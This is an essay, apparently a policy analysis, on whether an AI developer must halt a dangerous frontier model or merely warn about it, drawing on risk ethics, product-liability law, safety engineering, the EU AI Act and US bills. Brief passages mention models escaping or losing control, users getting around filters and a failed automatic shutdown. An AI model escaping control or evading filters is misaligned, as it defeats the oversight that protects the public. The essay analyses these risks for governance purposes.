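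The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a fair exchange of risks, in which the people exposed to a risk must also benefit from the system that imposes it. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it. A developer's executives belong to all three groups, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but most people who would die had no part in the decision. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the executives to a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Risking his own life doesn't entitle the driver to risk his passengers' lives, though unlike the executives, he asks them first.

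The choice of theory matters less when the possible harm is very large. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $5 million a life, that is a $40 billion loss, so even cost-benefit analysis could require a long halt. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but the probabilities experts report are not tiny. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put five of 24 risks above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10 percent chance over five years would be intolerable.

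A developer that justifies each model on its own may also impose a total risk that nobody would accept, because the risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, given its possible benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

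### The patients who would have benefited

The strongest argument against halting is that people will die waiting for the cures that advanced AI could bring. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would prevent nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-week delay would let about seven million people die. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

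Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 percent if people gained only 20 years. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, whereas most halts only postpone a launch. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best course in many of his models is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers would learn fastest from the finished system. He says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy by itself.

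For a patient with cancer, losing a benefit can be as bad as suffering a harm, since he will be just as dead whether the disease or an AI agent kills him. Keating points out that benefits rarely add as much as injuries take away, but this benefit would prevent a death. Kamm gives a better reason to distinguish losing a benefit from suffering a harm. Someone we let die loses only the life he would have had with our help, while someone we kill usually loses a life he had without it. The patient has a strong claim to medical research, but the person a model would kill has a stronger claim not to be killed.

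This reply doesn't fully answer the surgery analogy, because surgery endangers the same person it is meant to save. If a launch improved everyone's prospects, it might count as a fair exchange of risks. But people's prospects differ, and Bostrom recognises that old and sick people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do. A surgeon also needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. Without such agreement, the developer is more like a surgeon who operates on a whole ward because he has calculated that the average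 patient will live longer.

Halting can also increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that already has a somewhat dangerous AI model and can catch up quickly after a pause because computing power has continued to grow. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total instead, because the developer's model is more dangerous by then. These numbers depend on the paper's assumptions, but the possibility that a pause increases the danger is a reason to halt carefully and seldom a reason to speed up development. A developer that halts training should consider whether it must also lock down what it has already built.

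### What the source of a danger owes first

A developer that creates a danger can't give its own losses as much weight as a bystander could, so k in the earlier formula should be higher. No one can say exactly how much higher, but lost profit or a lost lead over competitors would not excuse a serious risk to strangers' lives. Benefits to other people still matter, and so does the separate argument that competitors would create the same danger anyway.

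Whoever creates a danger also has to justify it to the people at risk. In 3:16am's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says that she has a good moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody can demand she justify not running it. A driver who speeds towards a crossing, however, has to justify it to the people there. Häggström accordingly thinks that developers must convincingly show, before deployment, that the risk is small. If the evidence is unclear, the developer hasn't shown this, and the people at risk don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before asking for a halt. By the same reasoning, after the first crash, Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was safe.

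Whoever creates a danger may still owe people a warning first. A poisoner should warn her victim at once if the poison is already in the pot, but if she is still holding the bottle, she should not pour it. A driver whose brakes have failed should sound her horn. A driver whose truck needs several seconds to stop should sound hers while braking. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in weights it has already published should tell people immediately because, like the driver with no brakes, it can't stop the danger itself. But sounding the horn doesn't excuse a driver for setting out when she knew her brakes were bad.

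## How law and engineering rank warnings against removing a hazard

When safety engineers choose between removing a hazard and warning people about it, they rank warnings last. For machinery, the order comes from the international standard ISO 12100. According to *3-step Method*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker Keyence, the designer first makes the machine itself as safe as possible, then adds guards and similar devices, and finally tells users about the remaining risk.

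The designer of a press that can crush a worker's hand might make the opening too narrow for a hand. If the press needs a wide opening, she can add a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it. She relies on signs and training only for whatever danger is left.

In an earlier edition of the standard, ISO (2003) justified this order from experience. Safety features built into the machine tend to keep working, whereas guards may fail, workers may get round them, and people may not follow instructions. A warning also has to work every time. If a worker reaches towards the press 200 times a day and obeys the sign 99.9 percent of the time, he puts his hand in danger about once every five days. ISO has kept the three steps in its draft of the next edition.

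The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a similar order for workplaces, called the hierarchy of controls. An employer should remove the hazard if possible, or else replace it with something less dangerous. Physical measures such as barriers and ventilation come next, followed by changes to how people work, which include training and warning signs. Protective equipment, such as respirators, comes last. The last two depend on workers doing the right thing all day.

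For an AI model, removing the hazard means leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or not training the model at all. Filters and monitoring are guards, and they have the weaknesses that ISO describes. Users find ways around filters, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. A published report on the model's dangers is information for users. The engineering order therefore favours a halt over a warning, but not always over good guards, since factories still use presses that need guards.

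Neither ranking binds a developer deciding whether to train a model. ISO 12100 is a voluntary standard for machinery, and the hierarchy of controls is advice about protecting workers. But engineers based both on long experience with accidents, so the rankings are good evidence that warnings often fail.

### From comment j to comment l

American product-liability law once gave warnings much more weight. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts may adopt. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts (1965) made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products. But under its comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. A manufacturer could therefore label a danger instead of removing it, even when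 removing it would have been cheap.

The third Restatement, published in 1998, rejected this. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Comment l adds that when a manufacturer can reasonably design out a risk, it must generally do so instead of giving a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk. The reasons are much like ISO's. A warning may not reach users, and those it reaches may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it.

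### The exploding tyre

A 16-inch Goodrich tyre exploded and injured Roberto Martinez while he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel rim. He believed the rim was 16 inches because a tyre of that size had just come off it. The new tyre had a red and yellow label with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air, and instructions never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez was leaning over the tyre, but he argued that Goodrich should have made a safer one. He didn't claim that the warning was inadequate.

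The dispute was about the bead, the ring of rubber-covered steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich wound several thin wires together like tape and joined the ends, and the bead tended to break near the join if that part settled into place last. Other companies used a single thicker wire, wound by computer, with no join. A Goodrich expert testified that on the wrong rim the taped bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, but the single wire would hold until at least 130. Another Goodrich witness accepted that a tyre with the single wire would not have exploded on Martinez. Both said they would want the single wire if someone they loved were inflating the tyre.

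Goodrich also had plenty of notice. One of the two companies that later merged to form it burst a tyre on the wrong rim in a 1976 test meant to gather evidence for lawsuits over broken beads. A competitor adopted the single wire for the same type of tyre in 1982. Goodrich began using it in another type in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), five of the Texas Supreme Court's nine justices rejected comment j and upheld the compensation for Martinez and his family. They held that an adequate warning doesn't prove a product is safe. It is one factor for a jury to weigh, along with the available designs, and this jury had enough evidence to find the tyre defective.

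The four dissenters also rejected comment j, but they thought this warning had left no significant risk. According to Justice Nathan Hecht, only one other person had claimed an injury from a tyre with such a label, though factories had made thousands of these tyres and more than 30 million of the larger wheels. The safer bead would not have removed the danger, because a mechanic could keep inflating the tyre until the bead broke. The wheel's makers could have stamped its size where anyone could see it, or designed it so that a 16-inch tyre didn't fit. Hecht also worried that careful customers would pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

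The record of injuries is a serious argument for the label, but measuring how much the label helped would require knowing how often people tried to fit labelled and unlabelled tyres to the wrong wheels. The safer bead could still break, but that is a weak reason to reject it, since it held at about twice the pressure and competitors had been selling it for years. Hecht is more persuasive about the wheel, but the tyre maker is still responsible for a defect in the tyre even if the wheel was defective too.

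### A safer product or no product

Comment l is less demanding than it may seem, because it compares a product with a safer version of the same product, while a halt may mean having no product at all. A Texas statute requires anyone who claims that a design is defective to prove that a safer alternative existed. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, the Texas Supreme Court repeated this requirement and added that the product's risks must outweigh its utility. A developer might argue that nobody knows how to build a safer model with the same abilities. If a court agreed, a warning might satisfy the law even for a very dangerous model.

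Under comment e to section 2 of the third Restatement, a court may find a product defective even without a safer alternative if it is so dangerous and has so little value that no reasonable person would sell it. The standard example is an exploding joke cigar. A model that also helps doctors and programmers is unlikely to qualify. But a developer that could make its model safer in six weeks has a safer alternative, and a warning is a poor justification for releasing the present version.

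American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A new EU directive does treat software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Product liability can therefore apply to AI developers directly, rather than only by analogy. But it works mainly by awarding damages after an injury, which would be of little use after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or left few people to sue it.

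### When a warning is enough

Under Comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. Hecht gives the example of aerosol cans, which explode if burned. Manufacturers can't easily prevent this, but users can easily avoid it.

More importantly, a medicine can be dangerous without being legally defective. Section 402A's comment k discusses the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm. Because untreated rabies leads to a dreadful death, the vaccine was not defective if it was properly prepared and came with a proper warning. The third Restatement treats prescription drugs similarly. A drug's design is defective only if a well-informed doctor would not prescribe it to any class of patients. The manufacturer generally warns the doctor, who can judge whether a particular patient should take the risk.

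Drug warnings work under favourable conditions. The person who bears the risk usually receives the benefit, a trained adviser helps them decide, and a regulator has reviewed the evidence before sale. Even then, regulators sometimes require more than a warning. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, so American patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests before a pharmacy will supply it. A frontier model with a warning is different because it may harm people who never use it, and they have no equivalent of a doctor who can refuse to prescribe it.

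### Warning and recall after sale

Under section 10 of the third Restatement, a seller that learns of a danger after a sale must warn customers if a reasonable seller would. This depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can find the people at risk, whether they already know about it, and whether they could act on the warning. The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to take reasonable care over a recall only if a government order requires the recall or the seller has chosen to begin one.

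The main reason not to impose a general duty to recall is expense. Tracing and retrieving millions of products can cost far more than sending letters, and if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older models, few manufacturers could afford to improve anything. Public agencies are also better placed than juries to decide when a recall is worth it. These reasons hardly apply to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, since it has no copies to trace. They apply more to published weights, but nobody can recall those.

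The narrow recall rule also doesn't let a company keep selling a product it knows is defective, because each new sale must meet the ordinary standard. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two 737 MAX crashes. Whether it should have delivered them is a separate question from whether it should have recalled the aircraft already in service.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad, or her parents. Poddar killed her after she came home.

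Her parents sued the university. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that the therapist had a duty to warn the intended victim. The court reheard the case and replaced that decision in 1976. Under the new rule, a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

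Suppose a patient is driving to his intended victim's house and she isn't answering her phone. A therapist with only a duty to warn might argue that leaving a message was enough, but one with a duty to protect also has to call the police. That duty may not require him to warn anyone if he gets the patient safely into hospital.

California's legislature later gave warnings more weight again by making therapists immune from damages if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat. This rule is clear, and it makes sense for therapists, who have little power over their patients and owe them confidentiality. It would be harder to defend for a developer, which controls its own training run and owes the model no confidentiality. *Tarasoff* is only an analogy here because it concerns therapists, but the 1976 rule is close to the duty to rescue in the example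 of the shout and the rope.

### Design first in the EU AI Act

The EU has written the engineers' order into AI law. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. This appears stricter than comment l, which asks for a safer design only where one is reasonable. The remaining risk must also be acceptable, so a provider can't make a system with unacceptable risks lawful by describing them accurately.

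Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But Articles 9 and 20 don't yet apply. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can therefore halt a model's availability in Europe, including models from American companies that sell there, but it could not stop those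 companies from training the next model in the United States.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

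SB 53 can support a halt indirectly, because it requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework includes a promise to stop training at a certain level of danger, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when the company breaks that promise. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Anthropic weakened a commitment to pause, and it could do so again. The maximum penalty is also very small for a company that raised $81 billion in November.

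New York came closer to requiring a halt. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including death or serious injury to at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The remaining requirements, mostly for disclosure and incident reporting, take effect on 1 January 2027.

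The ban would have been hard to apply because "unreasonable risk" is vague and developers would have made the first judgment. But courts already apply vague standards of reasonable care, and the ban would have given New York a reason to act before anyone was hurt. Under the final law, a developer can comply by publishing an accurate account of a model that it should not release.

### Federal proposals to block training or release

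By June, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible (Amodei, 2026). Several federal proposals in 2026 went further.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to publish their risk frameworks and the very largest to hire licensed auditors as well (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). It also includes a power to issue emergency orders (Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic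 had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft's terms. Amodei's own principles followed on 30 November (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Grounds | What they could halt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | Lori Trahan's office |
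| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, in consultation with other officials | Possible catastrophic harm | AI systems, which developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down | Ted Lieu's office |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Release or use | Stanciuc |
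| Amodei's November principles | The government, through a defined administrative process | Unacceptable risk to the public | Release, and internal training or deployment | Stanton |

Anthropic's October draft bill would have made a halt difficult to obtain. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders to block a model harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

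One reason to involve a court is that an official with power to stop a company's work could abuse it. Hashim thinks the draft shows Anthropic protecting itself from a capricious government. But a judge could protect the company by reviewing an order soon after an official issues it, rather than holding a trial first. The FRONTIER Act limits how long its orders last. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

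Both bills depend on the word "imminent". That can be a reasonable condition for an emergency power, but a dangerous training run may not look like an emergency until it is too late. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report much more than it would let the government stop. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four events that count as a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model, need not involve any harm. The Commerce Department could therefore receive a series of alarming reports and still lack grounds for an order. The FAA was in a similar position after the first 737 MAX crash, except that it already had the power to ground the fleet.

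An older bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the largest systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would put more of the burden on those who create the danger, which is right if developers owe the people at risk a justification. It would still leave a gap before deployment, when a model can already escape or reach people who would misuse it.

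Amodei's principles would cover that period. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they also include thresholds at which a developer could not train or deploy a more capable model without matching gains in safety. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can add to, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Injured people could then still rely on the rule in *Martinez*. His position also goes well beyond the October draft, which would have overridden several state laws, though Anthropic had already promised to rewrite that part. But Amodei has published an outline, not a bill, and "unacceptable risk" would need a definition.

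None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one political scientist told Stanton to expect a presidential veto. A California developer that believes its next model may be catastrophic must by law disclose a good deal about the danger, but no statute written for frontier AI requires it to stop training.

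## Whether a developer must halt when competitors would continue

No law stops every developer at once, so if one company halts alone, a competitor may train nearly the same model a few months later and create the same danger. If this substitution is likely enough, halting without assurance that others will also stop requires a large sacrifice from the developer and protects hardly anyone.

The argument for continuing gets stronger if some developers are more careful than others. Suppose the most careful of three leading companies halts. The other two take its customers and hire its researchers, and regulators come to treat their practices as normal. The public faces the danger at about the same time as before, but from companies with weaker safeguards. The people who worried most about the danger no longer have a frontier model to study. If halting would have these effects, the careful company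 does more good by continuing development.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) rejected most of this reasoning in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the company's ability to train models outran its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

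When Anthropic announced its policy, it explained that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The exception then grew, a change that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would admit how dangerous AI systems had become overall, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. But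 this provision was in a footnote, and the main text still promised to pause training if security fell short. Williams and Freund report that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to doing the latter alone. It conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

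In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action by everyone. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself; the research organisation RAND describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". This last reason is a strange one for dropping a promise to pause, because under the 2023 policy Anthropic was not to train a model it couldn't secure.

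An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case people worry about most.

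Later versions are a little more cautious. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That is not a commitment, though the pretraining delay in November showed that Anthropic will sometimes stop without one.

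Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but they already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they came to think the change was better than keeping a promise it would not have honoured. They are probably right that the new policy is more honest, but announcing that you won't do something doesn't remove a duty to do it, just as a borrower who says she won't repay a loan still owes the money. Whether Anthropic ought to halt depends on whether its argument about competitors is sound.

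### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes that companies jointly slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would first let evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic has already done. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

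He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He considers current models worth studying, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns competition, and it is a better argument against a halt by every democratic country than against a halt by one company. If Anthropic alone stopped training, OpenAI and Google would most likely take its place, and the United States could still be ahead of China without Anthropic's next model.

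Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he thought 85 was closer. He says the driver needs to stop either way. The comparison is fair about the danger, but it leaves out competitors. Amodei worries that if one developer stops, another will cause the same disaster.

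### Adding substitution to the example

In the earlier example, an AI system had a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people. A warning averted 18 of the 100 expected deaths and a halt averted 95. Let q be the probability that competitors recreate the whole danger after a halt. The halt then averts 95 × (1 − q) expected deaths, which is 47.5 if q is 0.5 but only 19 if q is 0.8, almost the same as the warning's 18.

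At 0.8, the developer still has reason to halt, because it can halt and also warn people. The halt leaves 81 expected deaths. If the warning works as well against a competitor's system as against the developer's own, it averts 18 percent of those, or about 15. The halt and the warning together avert about 34.

| Probability of substitution | Warning alone averts | Halt alone averts | Both together avert |
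|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 95 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 47.5 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 5 | 22 |

A developer that has already decided to warn people would still avert about 16 more expected deaths by halting, even if competitors are 80 percent likely to recreate the danger. Whether it must halt depends on the size of the sacrifice and on k, the weight it must give to harm to others.

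The developer has a better argument for continuing if its competitors are more careless. If their system would be one and a half times as dangerous, then at a probability of 0.8, a halt would leave 121 expected deaths (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 150), 21 more than if the developer had continued. With these numbers, halting leads to more expected deaths than continuing once the competitors' system is more than about 24 percent more dangerous. This calculation underlies Anthropic's fear of letting the least careful companies set the pace, and it could be right. But it requires the developer to show that its competitors' systems would be considerably more dangerous, not just that they would exist.

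The calculation also assumes that the competitor's model replaces the developer's. If the competitor is going to train its model anyway, there may be two dangerous models instead of one. Suppose each training run has its own 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. If both companies go ahead, there are about 200 expected deaths, and a halt by one of them averts 100, just as it would if that company had no competitors. The risks of training accidents mostly add up in this way. The risks of misuse add up less, because criminals who already have one good hacking tool gain less from a second. A developer should therefore subtract from the benefit of halting only the danger that its halt would cause others to create, for instance by freeing customers, chips or staff for them.

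### Who estimates the probability

Nobody can observe q, and the developer has good reason to want it to be high. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in that position could honestly estimate q at 0.8 when a neutral observer would estimate 0.5. That difference lowers the number of expected deaths the halt alone would avert from 47.5 to 19.

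Williams and Freund similarly argue that keeping the old exception for competitors would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Version 3.0 includes some protection against this. If such a claim plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but an independent estimate of the added risk would be more convincing.

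Competitors' plans also depend partly on what the developer does. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, induces others to race too. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, for example, other developers quickly put far more effort into the same method. A leading company that halts may therefore slow its competitors, at least for a while, because they have less to copy and less reason to fear falling behind. If every company continues because it expects the others to, their predictions may all be correct even though they could all have stopped.

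### Whether someone else's wrong excuses one's own

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. In the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim he made no difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

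This is a good answer to a developer that says its own addition to the risk is too small to matter, a claim close to one Anthropic made in 2025. It doesn't work against a developer whose place a competitor would take. If one bandit stays at home and a reserve takes the beans he would have taken, the villagers lose just as much. A consequentialist would say that a bandit who is certain to be replaced does no extra harm by going, unless his example encourages others. But the consequentialist should also want proof that a reserve exists, is ready to go, and would otherwise have stayed at home.

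Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), describes George, a chemist who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family needs the money and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objects that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

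The consequentialist can reply that George would be putting his own moral purity ahead of the people the weapons might kill. Williams took this objection seriously in extreme cases. In another of his examples, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to let nineteen go if a traveller called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was as obvious as utilitarians suppose.

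Neither example gives a leading developer much support for continuing. George would do the work reluctantly and slowly, which is the reason for giving him the job instead of his rival. A leading company works about as fast as anyone, so it is more like the zealous rival. Even someone who thinks George should take the job could therefore tell the company to halt. Jim can see the captain's soldiers ready to fire, and he knows that shooting one captive will save nineteen. But a developer that trains a dangerous model to keep a worse one off the market can only forecast what its competitors will do and how much difference its own model will make.

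Many people would object that a wrong act is still wrong even if somebody else would otherwise do it. A hired killer can't defend himself by showing that his client had a second killer waiting, because the victim had just as much right not to be killed.

A consequentialist might answer that the rule against murder is useful because nearly everyone keeps it and the courts punish those who don't. If competitors ignore a rule and nobody enforces it, a developer that keeps it alone may save no one. Similarly, few people who would like a world without nuclear weapons think that their own country should disarm first. But a country can keep its weapons without using them, whereas a developer can't train a dangerous model without exposing people to the danger. A consequentialist should also recognise that people calculate badly when they stand to gain from the answer, and that firm rules protect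 others from their mistakes. Developers' estimates of substitution are a good example, because developers gain from concluding that competitors would cause the same harm anyway.

The developer's exact claim about its competitors therefore matters. If it claims only that they would impose the same risk, it offers the people in danger nothing in return for imposing that risk itself. Those people would be no worse off if it stopped, and it would no longer be wronging them. If it claims that they are safer because it continues, it does offer them something, like the officials who moved hazardous waste away from the water supply. That could justify continuing, but the developer would need evidence that the people at risk could reasonably accept.

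### Halting to persuade others

A halt might also change what competitors and governments do. A company can easily issue a warning it doesn't believe, but hardly anyone would close a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars without believing that the danger was real. A government that had ignored the warning might therefore take the closure seriously, as might employees of the remaining companies. Williams and Freund likewise think that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have been a credible signal and might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company finds the risk unacceptably high and goes ahead anyway.

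In the example, halting and warning together avert about 34 expected deaths if the substitution probability is 0.8. If halting also creates a one-in-five chance that a government stops every developer, they avert about 46.

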